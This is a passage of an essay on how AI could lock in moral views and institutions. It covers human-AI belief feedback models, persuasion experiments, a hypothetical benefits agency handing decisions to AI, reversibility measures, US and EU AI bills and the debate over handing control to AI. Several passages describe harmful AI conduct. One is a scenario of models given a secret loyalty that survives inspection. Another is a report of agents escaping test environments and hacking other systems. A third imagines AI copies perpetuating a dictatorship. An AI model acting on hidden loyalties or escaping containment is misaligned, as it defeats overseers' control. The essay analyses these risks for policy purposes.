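If *w* is 0.2 and there is no assistant, people's values lag 5 years behind conditions. An assistant with a pull of 0.3 increases the lag to 20 years if it updates slowly, at a rate of 0.1, but only to 7.5 years if it updates at 0.6. Even with the 20-year lag, people's values keep moving at the same speed as conditions, so the paper's term "value lock-in" is too strong for this version.

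The user may not notice the lag. In the model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either of them has kept up with changes in the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and recommend assistants that adapt faster. The model shows how a delay could arise, but its parameters don't come from measurements of real users.

### A model in which early errors persist

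People who consult the same AI could also make one another too confident. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a feedback loop between people and AI can lead a population to settle on a false belief. AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and learns from them again. People treat the AI's answers as independent evidence, although those answers are partly based on their own earlier opinions.

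Their mathematical model has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each agent takes a noisy measurement of the number. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements, and its confidence in that estimate, *p*, grows steadily as measurements accumulate. Each agent also has a combined belief, which includes what it has received from others. The AI receives every user's combined belief and each user receives the AI's, but users don't communicate with one another.

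The weight λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as equal to one's own evidence, while a weight of 0.1 counts it for a tenth as much. Confidence in the combined beliefs, *q*, then changes as follows:

*q*(user, next round) = *p* + λ₂ × *q*(AI, this round)

*q*(AI, next round) = *p* + λ₁ × (*N* − 1) × *q*(user, this round)

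An opinion that travels from the users to the AI and back therefore returns with its weight multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, old opinions fade with each trip and new measurements correct them. Above 1, old opinions gain weight on every trip. The threshold is

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With 100 users and mutual trust of 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is exactly 1. Combined beliefs still approach the truth at that point, but everyone becomes more confident than the evidence justifies. At a trust of 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the weight of an old opinion grows by 21 percent on every trip. New measurements can then never outweigh the early ones, because they add evidence at a steady rate while the weight of the early ones compounds.

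In the equations, the first ten rounds permanently keep about 61 percent of the weight in the combined belief when trust is 0.11. If a shared misconception makes every measurement 10 units too high during those rounds, and later measurements are accurate on average, the private estimates are only about 0.1 too high after 1,000 rounds. The combined belief, however, permanently stays about 6 too high. At a trust of 0.09, it would recover almost as well as the private estimates.

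The result is about combined beliefs. A user's private estimate still approaches the truth, because it uses only that person's own measurements. In principle, people could correct their combined beliefs by going back to those measurements, but in the model nobody realises that the AI's opinion includes their own opinion.

"False" can also mean very slightly wrong. The theorem shows that above the threshold the combined belief will almost certainly never settle exactly on the truth. If the users' errors are independent, averaging cancels most of them, and with the numbers above the permanent error is typically about 3 percent of the error in a single measurement. The harm is greater when people start with the same mistake, which easily happens in moral matters, since whole societies once accepted slavery.

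Another weakness is that the threshold becomes easy to cross with more users only if trust stays the same. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI simply averaged its 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Some people may do so on medical or legal questions, but this requires much more trust than 0.11.

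### The simulation and the ChatGPT records

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 AI agents opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert but that only summarised their own views. On one topic, the agents began in two camps and held almost identical opinions after 200 rounds. On all four, the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this pattern held across eight runs.

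The same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played all 100 people and the authority, which limits what the simulation can establish about real people. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, finds that language models produce systematically similar opinions when they stand in for people. Adding more detail to each simulated person doesn't reliably fix this. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) notes that when a group of AI agents loses diversity, the loss may come from their conversations or from the model itself. The agents in this simulation also received no new evidence from outside, so it didn't test whether facts could have changed their minds.

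To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They used AI to extract the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then selected the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

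The main measure of diversity runs from 0, when concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. Suppose the tree holds 1,000,000 concepts, and the smallest branch containing any two that users mention holds 1,000. Diversity is then 0.5, because the scale is logarithmic and 1,000 has half as many zeros as 1,000,000.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. The researchers suggest that users may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts. A loop affecting everyone should have moved diversity in the same direction in both groups, so the yearly trends give the hypothesis only weak support.

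The researchers also looked for sudden bends in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one, reasoning that most other causes would act gradually. On the main measure, value-laden diversity turned downwards at all three updates they could study, although other measures gave mixed results for the last one. In a further test that followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

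Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different things because it is better at some tasks. The measure records which subjects people bring up, not what they believe about them. Two users who both ask about abortion add little diversity even if they completely disagree, and someone who stops asking about religion may still hold the same faith. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), no one has studied the full loop, in which people influenced by AI supply the data for the next AI.

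### Moral advice can change people's judgments

Experiments on individuals are clearer and show that AI can change moral judgments quickly. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and the other reasoned about which choice would have the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots before answering again, and two weeks after that they answered alone a third time.

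Some of the dilemmas involved a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and others involved a similar act that would not. Comparing each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma gave one score for following rules and another for weighing consequences. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more attached to rules, and those who had talked to the other chatbot put more weight on consequences. The differences between the groups were large, at 0.90 standard deviations for rules and 0.98 for consequences. Two weeks later they were 0.53 and 0.73, or about 60 and 75 percent of their original size.

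In the second experiment, 274 Americans judged 11 new policies after discussing the dilemmas. Neither chatbot had mentioned the policies, which ranged from freedom of abortion and gun restrictions to the death penalty and compulsory vaccination. Increased attachment to rules made people less willing to vote for each of them. Because the policies come from both political sides, the rule-based chatbot seems to have made people warier of change in general. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect.

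That is the most direct evidence that a model's values could slow moral change. But it comes from a statistical analysis of how attachment to rules affected people's judgments, and the participants only imagined a vote. The study also had no comparison group that talked to a human philosopher. A third study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), also lacked a human comparison. More than 30 percent of its participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI's counterarguments, but a person's counterarguments might have worked as well.

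People can change their views and still become more alike as a group. If two people hold views at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and each moves 30 percent of the way towards a model's answer at 5, they end up at 2.9 and 7.1. The distance between them shrinks from 6 to 4.2. It would shrink by the same amount if the model's answer were at 9, but both people would move upwards. Experiments that assign people to models with opposite values therefore show how strong AI's influence can be, but not what happens when everyone uses the same model.

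### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these studies were paid to discuss moral questions, which may seldom come up when they use AI for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic situation. They built a general chatbot and had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for an eight-week experiment.

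One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

| | Average shift towards the chatbot's side | Estimated change in support for a 1,500-dollar monthly payment (95 percent confidence interval) |
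|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot failed mainly because it had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40 percent of users still never encountered it. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, their average shift was about 0.057 standard deviations, still far less than the shift from the open conversation. The covert chatbot could mention the policy only in passing, so even these users received a much weaker argument.

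These results are good evidence against the fear that a company could steer its users on a chosen policy with little risk of discovery. They are less reassuring about moral advice. Someone who asks an AI whether to report a friend's crime or put a parent in a care home is having an open conversation on a moral subject, and the model's usual values will affect the answer. The experiment also had every group use AI for three months, so comparing the groups can't show whether ordinary AI shifts everyone's views in the same direction.

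Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long it lasts. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later, similar to what Lyu and colleagues found for attachment to rules after two weeks. An effect that lasts a few weeks is long enough to affect an election, but it is little evidence of whether a generation's moral views will change.

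### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

The strongest evidence of growing sameness comes from experiments. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) summarises one by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers judged more creative individually but more similar as a group. In another experiment, people who wrote with a model trained on human feedback produced less varied content than people who wrote alone, and the text the model contributed accounted for the difference.

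One explanation is that the models have a narrow range of concepts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research showing that models trained to follow human preferences are far less conceptually diverse than human populations. This training rewards answers that most raters like, which may make unusual answers rarer even when they are good.

Evidence from actual writing is less consistent. *SlopBench* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts in which writing assistants reduced variation in complexity and made individual authors harder to recognise. But in *SlopBench*'s own comparison, every AI model's output was more diverse than the human reference texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers and found that vocabulary became wider, with one measure of variety up by 18.9 percent,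 while sentence lengths varied as much as before. Shared four-word phrases became about a tenth more common from 2021 to 2025, but that rise began before AI chatbots could have affected the papers, and the 2026 papers were back within the normal range.

These studies measure language or story ideas, and moral opinions can follow a different pattern. How similar two essays on euthanasia are in wording doesn't show whether they take the same position. On current evidence, AI can make people's work more alike under some conditions, but nobody has shown that it has narrowed the range of moral opinions across a whole society.

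### The case that AI will speed up moral change

AI may unsettle morals as the pill did, by removing the practical reason for a norm. Many societies expect healthy adults to earn their living. That norm makes sense while other people need their work, but it would become harder to defend if AI did most of the work and many people couldn't find jobs. AI also raises questions that older norms don't clearly cover, such as who is to blame when an AI agent causes harm, or whether a person can owe anything to an AI companion.

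A private conversation with AI can also give people arguments they would not hear at home. A teenager in a strict religious community can ask for the best case against its rules without a neighbour finding out. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People often hold such beliefs firmly, so this is evidence that AI can weaken firm opinions as well as reinforce them.

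*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews work suggesting that language models can reduce or increase the diversity of a group's ideas, depending on how people use them. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles may expose writers to more possibilities than one general assistant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to identify conditions in which personalised assistants preserve differences between writers.

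With a personalised assistant, each person may hear only their own views repeated. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely divides one large echo chamber into many small ones. In their model, though, a loop with a single user crosses the threshold only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, so either the user or the AI must give the other's belief more weight than its own evidence. Separate assistants are therefore less likely to lock a whole society into one mistake, but they could still delay each user's change of mind, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

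AI will probably make people reconsider some norms, because it changes what they can do and what work others need from them. Moral views could still become locked in later. In Swierstra's account, a period of argument usually ends in a new settled morality. If most people discussed these norms with the same few models, they could quickly adopt much the same new view and then be slow to question it.

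### How a long trial could tell the outcomes apart

Less diversity, slower change and belief lock-in can each occur without the others, though writers often treat them as stages of one process. People in a society who agree on almost everything can still change their minds together when new evidence arrives, while a very diverse society can change slowly because each group sticks to its own view. Belief lock-in requires that a population hold a belief confidently and hardly respond to strong evidence against it, no matter how much time passes.

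A trial could separate them by giving several populations the same new evidence. Suppose it concerned whether an animal that people commonly eat can feel pain, and shifted average opinion by 10 points within a year among people who didn't use AI. AI users might respond in any of these ways:

| Outcome among AI users | Differences of opinion before the evidence | Shift after one year | Shift after five years |
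|---|---|---|---|
| Less diversity only | Smaller | 10 points | 10 points |
| Slower change only | Unchanged | 4 points | 10 points |
| Belief lock-in | Usually smaller | 1 point | 1 point |

The trial would have to last several years, because slower change and lock-in could be hard to tell apart after only one. Researchers would need to assign whole schools or towns to each condition, because people pick up moral views from one another. Some communities would use no AI, some would share a model that never changed, and others would share a model that its developers regularly retrained on the community's conversations. If communities with the retrained model responded less to new evidence than those with the unchanging model, the feedback loop between users and model would be a likely cause. A fourth group could choose among models with different values, which would test whether sharing one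 model matters.

The researchers could also check whether people's later opinions were too easy to predict from their earlier ones. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to AI models' reasoning. If someone weighs evidence well, their current view shouldn't predict which way they will move next, because it already reflects everything they know. If people who lean towards a view keep moving further towards it whatever they read, they are entrenching it. At the end, the communities could stop using their shared model for a year. If they then began to respond to evidence normally, the lock-in would have depended on continued use of the model.

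The experiment by Velez and colleagues is a practical starting point, since 2,566 of its 3,160 participants completed the final survey. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes what a chatbot tells randomly chosen users, and note that AI companies could run larger trials on their own products. Reliably detecting a shift as small as 0.034 standard deviations with the same design would require about 5,600 people to finish, and assigning whole towns would raise that number considerably. Communities that don't use AI will also become harder to find, and their members may still take in its moral views from friends, teachers and newspapers that use it.

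## Who could still change course, and how that ability might be kept

People whose moral views stay open may still be unable to act on them. Changing course with AI may require three separate abilities: to retrain or replace a model, to stop using AI for a task altogether, and to redirect a society by changing what its institutions aim at and whom they answer to.

People can lose any one of these abilities and keep the others. The Pentagon was able to change its model when it removed Claude, but its staff came to rely on AI more, so it was no closer to being able to stop a use. A government can ban an open-weight model from its own offices even though the developer can't recall the copies. A dictator might be able to change any model and stop any use within a day, even though everyone else has lost the power to redirect their society.

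| Ability | A few people hold it | AI systems hold it | Nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a model | A company's executives alone decide how to train it | AI trains its successors without real supervision | The developer has published it and copies are everywhere |
| Stop a use | Only the supplier can switch the system off | An AI monitor decides whether the system keeps running | Nobody left can do the work |
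| Redirect a society | A small group controls the army and the choice of candidates | AI enforces rules that people can't amend | People no longer understand what they would need to change |

### How control could pass to a few people, to AI or to no one

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI could concentrate power more than earlier technologies did. It could free leaders from needing other people's cooperation, as Kulveit and colleagues also expect, and it could make money much easier to turn into labour. A billionaire who wants 10,000 more engineers now has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to join, but with enough chips could copy an AI engineer 10,000 times.

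Hadshar worries most about a combination of power grabs, concentrated wealth and a public that can no longer tell what is happening. In one scenario, the head of an AI company gives its models a secret loyalty, which each generation of models builds into the next. The company sells the models to governments until important military and civilian systems obey one person outside the state.

Inspections might not catch a hidden loyalty in time. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of discovering it in each generation, they would have a 67 percent chance of finding it within five generations. If they relied on an AI system with the same loyalty, repeating the inspection would add very little.

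Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In another of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. Most people accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Voters could still get a benefit raised, but they couldn't change important decisions like these.

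Hadshar says this would be far more extreme than anything in the past, but would not be very concerned about it if AI stayed at its present level. The argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and on a small group having much better access to it than everyone else. The second condition would fail if computing power were cheap and models that anyone could run stayed close behind the leading ones.

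Control can also pass from a few people to AI. In the Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. This would start as one man's dictatorship, but after his death AI systems would hold all three abilities, and the regime could continue indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

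The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a world in which nobody is in charge. He worries that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). People might then keep every legal right to change their financial and political systems but not know which change would help.

### A benefits agency that hands decisions to AI

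An imaginary benefits agency has 400 caseworkers, who each decide 500 claims a year, or 200,000 in all. In the first year of a trial, AI decides a fifth of the claims and every caseworker keeps their job. By the tenth year it decides all of them, and only 40 caseworkers remain, to hear appeals. The work of going back changes in the meantime:

| What reversal needs | Year one | Year ten |
|---|---|---|
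| Staff | Give the claims back to caseworkers who still know the rules | Recruit and train 360 people |
| Records | Read case files that contain a person's written reasons | Convert files in a format made for the supplier's AI, many with no reasons a person can follow |
| Law | Withdraw the minister's permission for the trial | Amend laws that promise a decision within a day |
| Budget | Go on paying existing salaries | Find 21.6 million dollars a year, at 60,000 dollars per caseworker, after the government has spent the savings elsewhere |
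| Political support | Win over a few managers, with the staff union's help | Persuade claimants to accept slower payments, with few caseworkers left to campaign |

Staff would probably take the longest to replace, because newcomers learn the work from experienced colleagues. If one caseworker in ten leaves each year, and every two caseworkers can train one newcomer a year, the workforce can grow by 40 percent annually. The agency would need about seven years to get from 40 people back to 400. It would take longer if faster decisions had encouraged more people to claim.

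In year ten, the supplier could still correct the model within a day, and the legislature could still change who qualifies for benefits. The agency has lost only the ability to stop using AI, and nobody decided to give that up. But this loss can also weaken the legislature's control. Legislators who want a more generous benefit will ask the agency what it would cost, and the agency will ask its AI. If the estimate is much too high, no caseworker will know enough to challenge it, and the legislators may drop a reform that most of them wanted.

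Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that correction can be slow even when the people needed to make it are still there. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not modern AI. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported when claiming benefits. Someone who had earned 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half seemed to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and could be told to repay benefits. Critics had publicly explained the error by early 2017, but the government, which had counted on the savings, kept using the method until late 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund 721 million dollars.

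### Choosing decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, did not think better forecasting would solve problems like these. He proposed a way of deciding under ignorance, when people can't list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. They should prefer decisions whose errors are quick to detect and cheap to correct. As a rough formula,

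cost of an error = monthly harm × (months to notice + months to correct) + cost of the correction.

The benefits agency might be choosing between one large AI system that would save $10 million a year and several small ones that would save $7 million. A serious fault in either would do $2 million of harm a month. With the large system, staff would take 24 months to notice the fault and 12 to correct it, and the correction would cost $20 million, bringing the total cost, including the harm, to $92 million. With the small systems, they would take three months to notice it and one to correct it, and the correction would cost $1 million, for a total of $9 million.

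Over ten years, the large system is 30 million dollars better if no fault occurs and 53 million worse if one does, so the small systems are the better choice if the chance of such a fault is above about 36 percent. Nobody knows that chance for a new technology, but the agency can at least ask whether it would bet on the chance being lower. The calculation also shows that reversibility can cost too much. Reversibility is also little help against harms that can't be corrected at all, such as deaths.

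The agency could notice errors sooner, and cheaply, by having caseworkers decide a random 2 percent of claims without seeing the AI's answer. That is 4,000 claims, a year's work for eight people. If the AI wrongly refused one claimant in fifty, the sample would contain about 80 such refusals. If the agency relied on appeals instead, and only 5 percent of those wrongly refused appealed, it would see an error rate of 0.1 percent when the true rate was 2 percent.

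Other measures keep open the option of acting once somebody has noticed an error:

| Measure | Lock-in it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on delegated authority | A distribution of power | Repeated votes, and uncertainty for suppliers |
| Human fallback capacity | AI as a whole | Salaries for work that AI could do more cheaply |
| Portable data | One product | Common formats, and more chances for data to leak |
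| Staged commitment | One product and AI as a whole | Later savings, and ground lost to faster rivals |

**Expiry dates.** If a law lets AI decide claims for only five years at a time, supporters must win a vote to continue, rather than opponents having to win one to stop it, as is normal. Legislators may still renew such powers too easily. The United States Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020. An expiry date also won't work if the agency can't pay anyone without AI, because no legislature would let payments stop.

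**Fallback capacity.** The agency could keep another 100 caseworkers, who would go on deciding a quarter of the claims. They would cost $6 million a year, a little over a quarter of what the agency saves on salaries. With 140 people instead of 40, it could rebuild its full workforce in a little over three years instead of seven. The caseworkers would have to decide real claims without AI, or they might lose skill, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have.

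A contract can require the supplier to hand over past decisions, the reasons for them and a set of test cases in a format its rivals can read. This makes the model easier to replace. It doesn't make AI itself easier to give up, and may make it harder, because managers who trust that they can always change supplier will feel safer dismissing staff.

In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans recommends more small experiments rather than a choice between AI and no AI. Such experiments can reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. He also recommends reforming institutions and infrastructure to make adoption easier to reverse. Small trials will miss harms that appear only at scale, such as caseworkers disappearing from the job market, so adoption should expand in stages, each long enough for people to study its effects before the next begins.

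None of these measures does much about value lock-in. If new caseworkers learn the job from AI, they may also learn its standards for who deserves help, and reviewing a blind sample of their decisions would then reveal nothing wrong. The agency could guard against this by publishing its criteria and asking people who don't use the system, including claimants, to review them.

### The lock-in paradox

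A society that leaves every question open can't stop a group from seizing power and settling them all at once. MacAskill therefore thinks such a society may have to lock in some institutions, and he calls this the lock-in paradox. It resembles the older paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may have to refuse to tolerate those who would destroy it.

Some constitutions restrict amendments to keep future choices open. Germany's forbids any amendment that would end the protection of human dignity or the democratic order. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by voting twice, with an election in between. If a dangerous group had a 30 percent chance of winning each election, and the results were independent, it would have only a 9 percent chance of winning two in a row. The same rule also blocks some good reforms. If a reform's supporters had a 70 percent chance of winning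 each election, they would have only a 49 percent chance of winning both.

Making a procedure permanent is safer than making a policy permanent. If every grant of authority to AI must expire, later voters can decide whether to renew it, whereas under a permanent ban on AI caseworkers they could not decide to allow them. But a procedure also contains moral judgments, such as who may vote, and people who made one permanent now would do so while still knowing little about advanced AI.

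Somebody also has to enforce whatever is fixed, and Hanson's warning that a strong enough enforcer could become a permanent ruler applies here too. An AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes would not need a single enforcer, but each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. That would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has today. MacAskill thinks some such treaties could benefit both sides by sparing them the harm of conflict, and need not last forever. A time limit would make a treaty less likely to lock in a mistake, but it would also give both countries a reason to prepare for the day the treaty ended.

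### What governments can do now

The European Union has the clearest power to stop the use of a model. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). These powers may not cover a model that is still inside a laboratory. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

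The United States government showed with Fable 5 that it could force a company to withdraw a model, but Congress has passed no general law on the most advanced AI. Several bills followed particular incidents. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill-switch bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Neither proposal had a vote scheduled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

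*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to test models.
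- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

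The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

These bills mainly concern changing or stopping a model at its source. They would do little for a benefits agency that had already lost its caseworkers. They would also give one official, the Commerce Secretary, a great deal of power over AI. A president who wanted personally loyal AI systems could misuse that power, for example by blocking a company that refused to supply them. Requiring published reasons, quick court review and an expiry date for each order would reduce this danger while keeping the power to act in an emergency.

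Diplomatic statements have so far been much vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders accepted that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). The agreement restricts neither country much without a way to check compliance and a definition of "involved", which could otherwise describe a person who approves a thousand targets an hour.

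### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The phrase "human control" was also central to a public argument between AI companies that November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions and on past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

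People who favour handing over such decisions often cite self-driving cars. They argue that if these cars are statistically safer than human drivers, a society that insists on human drivers is choosing to let more people die. Once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, they think, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

Leaders of rival companies rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

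Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop, including developing new AI without enough supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

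The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Most of those remarks are compatible with his reply because they concern particular tasks. The hardest to reconcile with it is from a 2024 essay, in which he described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that the systems' judgment could derive from human values.

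Both sides say that people should govern and that AI should do more of the work. The benefits agency shows why these are hard to keep separate. In year one, AI only performs the task of deciding claims, under rules that people understand. By year ten, nobody can check its decisions or replace it, so in practice it has gained some power over who receives public money. Whether AI is performing a task or governing depends largely on whether people could still take the task back.

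Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they believe the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. The belief could be self-fulfilling, like the forecasts of Collingridge's energy planners. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adds that governments are likely to make much of their AI policy in response to successive emergencies, leaving little time for long-term questions.

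On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Pachocki's proposal for shared limits, which they described as limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say people's control of the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

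The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes a handover and praised OpenAI's statement, but warns in *AI #197* (2026) that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects strong forces to push societies towards a handover, and thinks every known alternative looks worse in some way once superintelligence exists. He argues that companies should not be trying to build a superintelligence if nobody can find a good plan even for one that does what its makers intended.

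### Measures for people who disagree about the future

People can act without first settling which of the three positions is right. Portable data, blind samples of decisions and staged trials catch ordinary mistakes, so they would be worth having even if AI proved no more disruptive than electricity. Expiry dates also make sense under all three positions. They remove outdated rules if AI is an ordinary technology, and give people a regular chance to bargain if they are slowly becoming dependent on it. If the danger is a permanent regime, expiry dates make it harder for leaders to extend a short period of power.

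Keeping large workforces as a fallback for AI is harder to justify if AI is an ordinary technology, because people would still do much of the work anyway. These workforces matter most if societies are gradually losing the ability to do without AI. People who fear that institutions could become permanent have a strong reason to want them in the army and the police, because soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to support a coup.

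Other measures each depend on one particular position being right. A tax meant to keep human workers in demand makes sense mainly if losing that demand would cost people their influence. A treaty that AI systems enforce is worth its risks only if a permanent ruler or a ruinous conflict is a real possibility. Publishing the most powerful models to prevent concentration of power is a good general policy only if AI stays an ordinary technology, because nobody can recall a published model that proves dangerous.

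A government can lift a restriction later, so Collingridge's rule favours restricting the most powerful models while people still disagree about the danger. But the few companies allowed to build them would earn money and influence that they could use to keep rivals out, so the restriction would need an expiry date.
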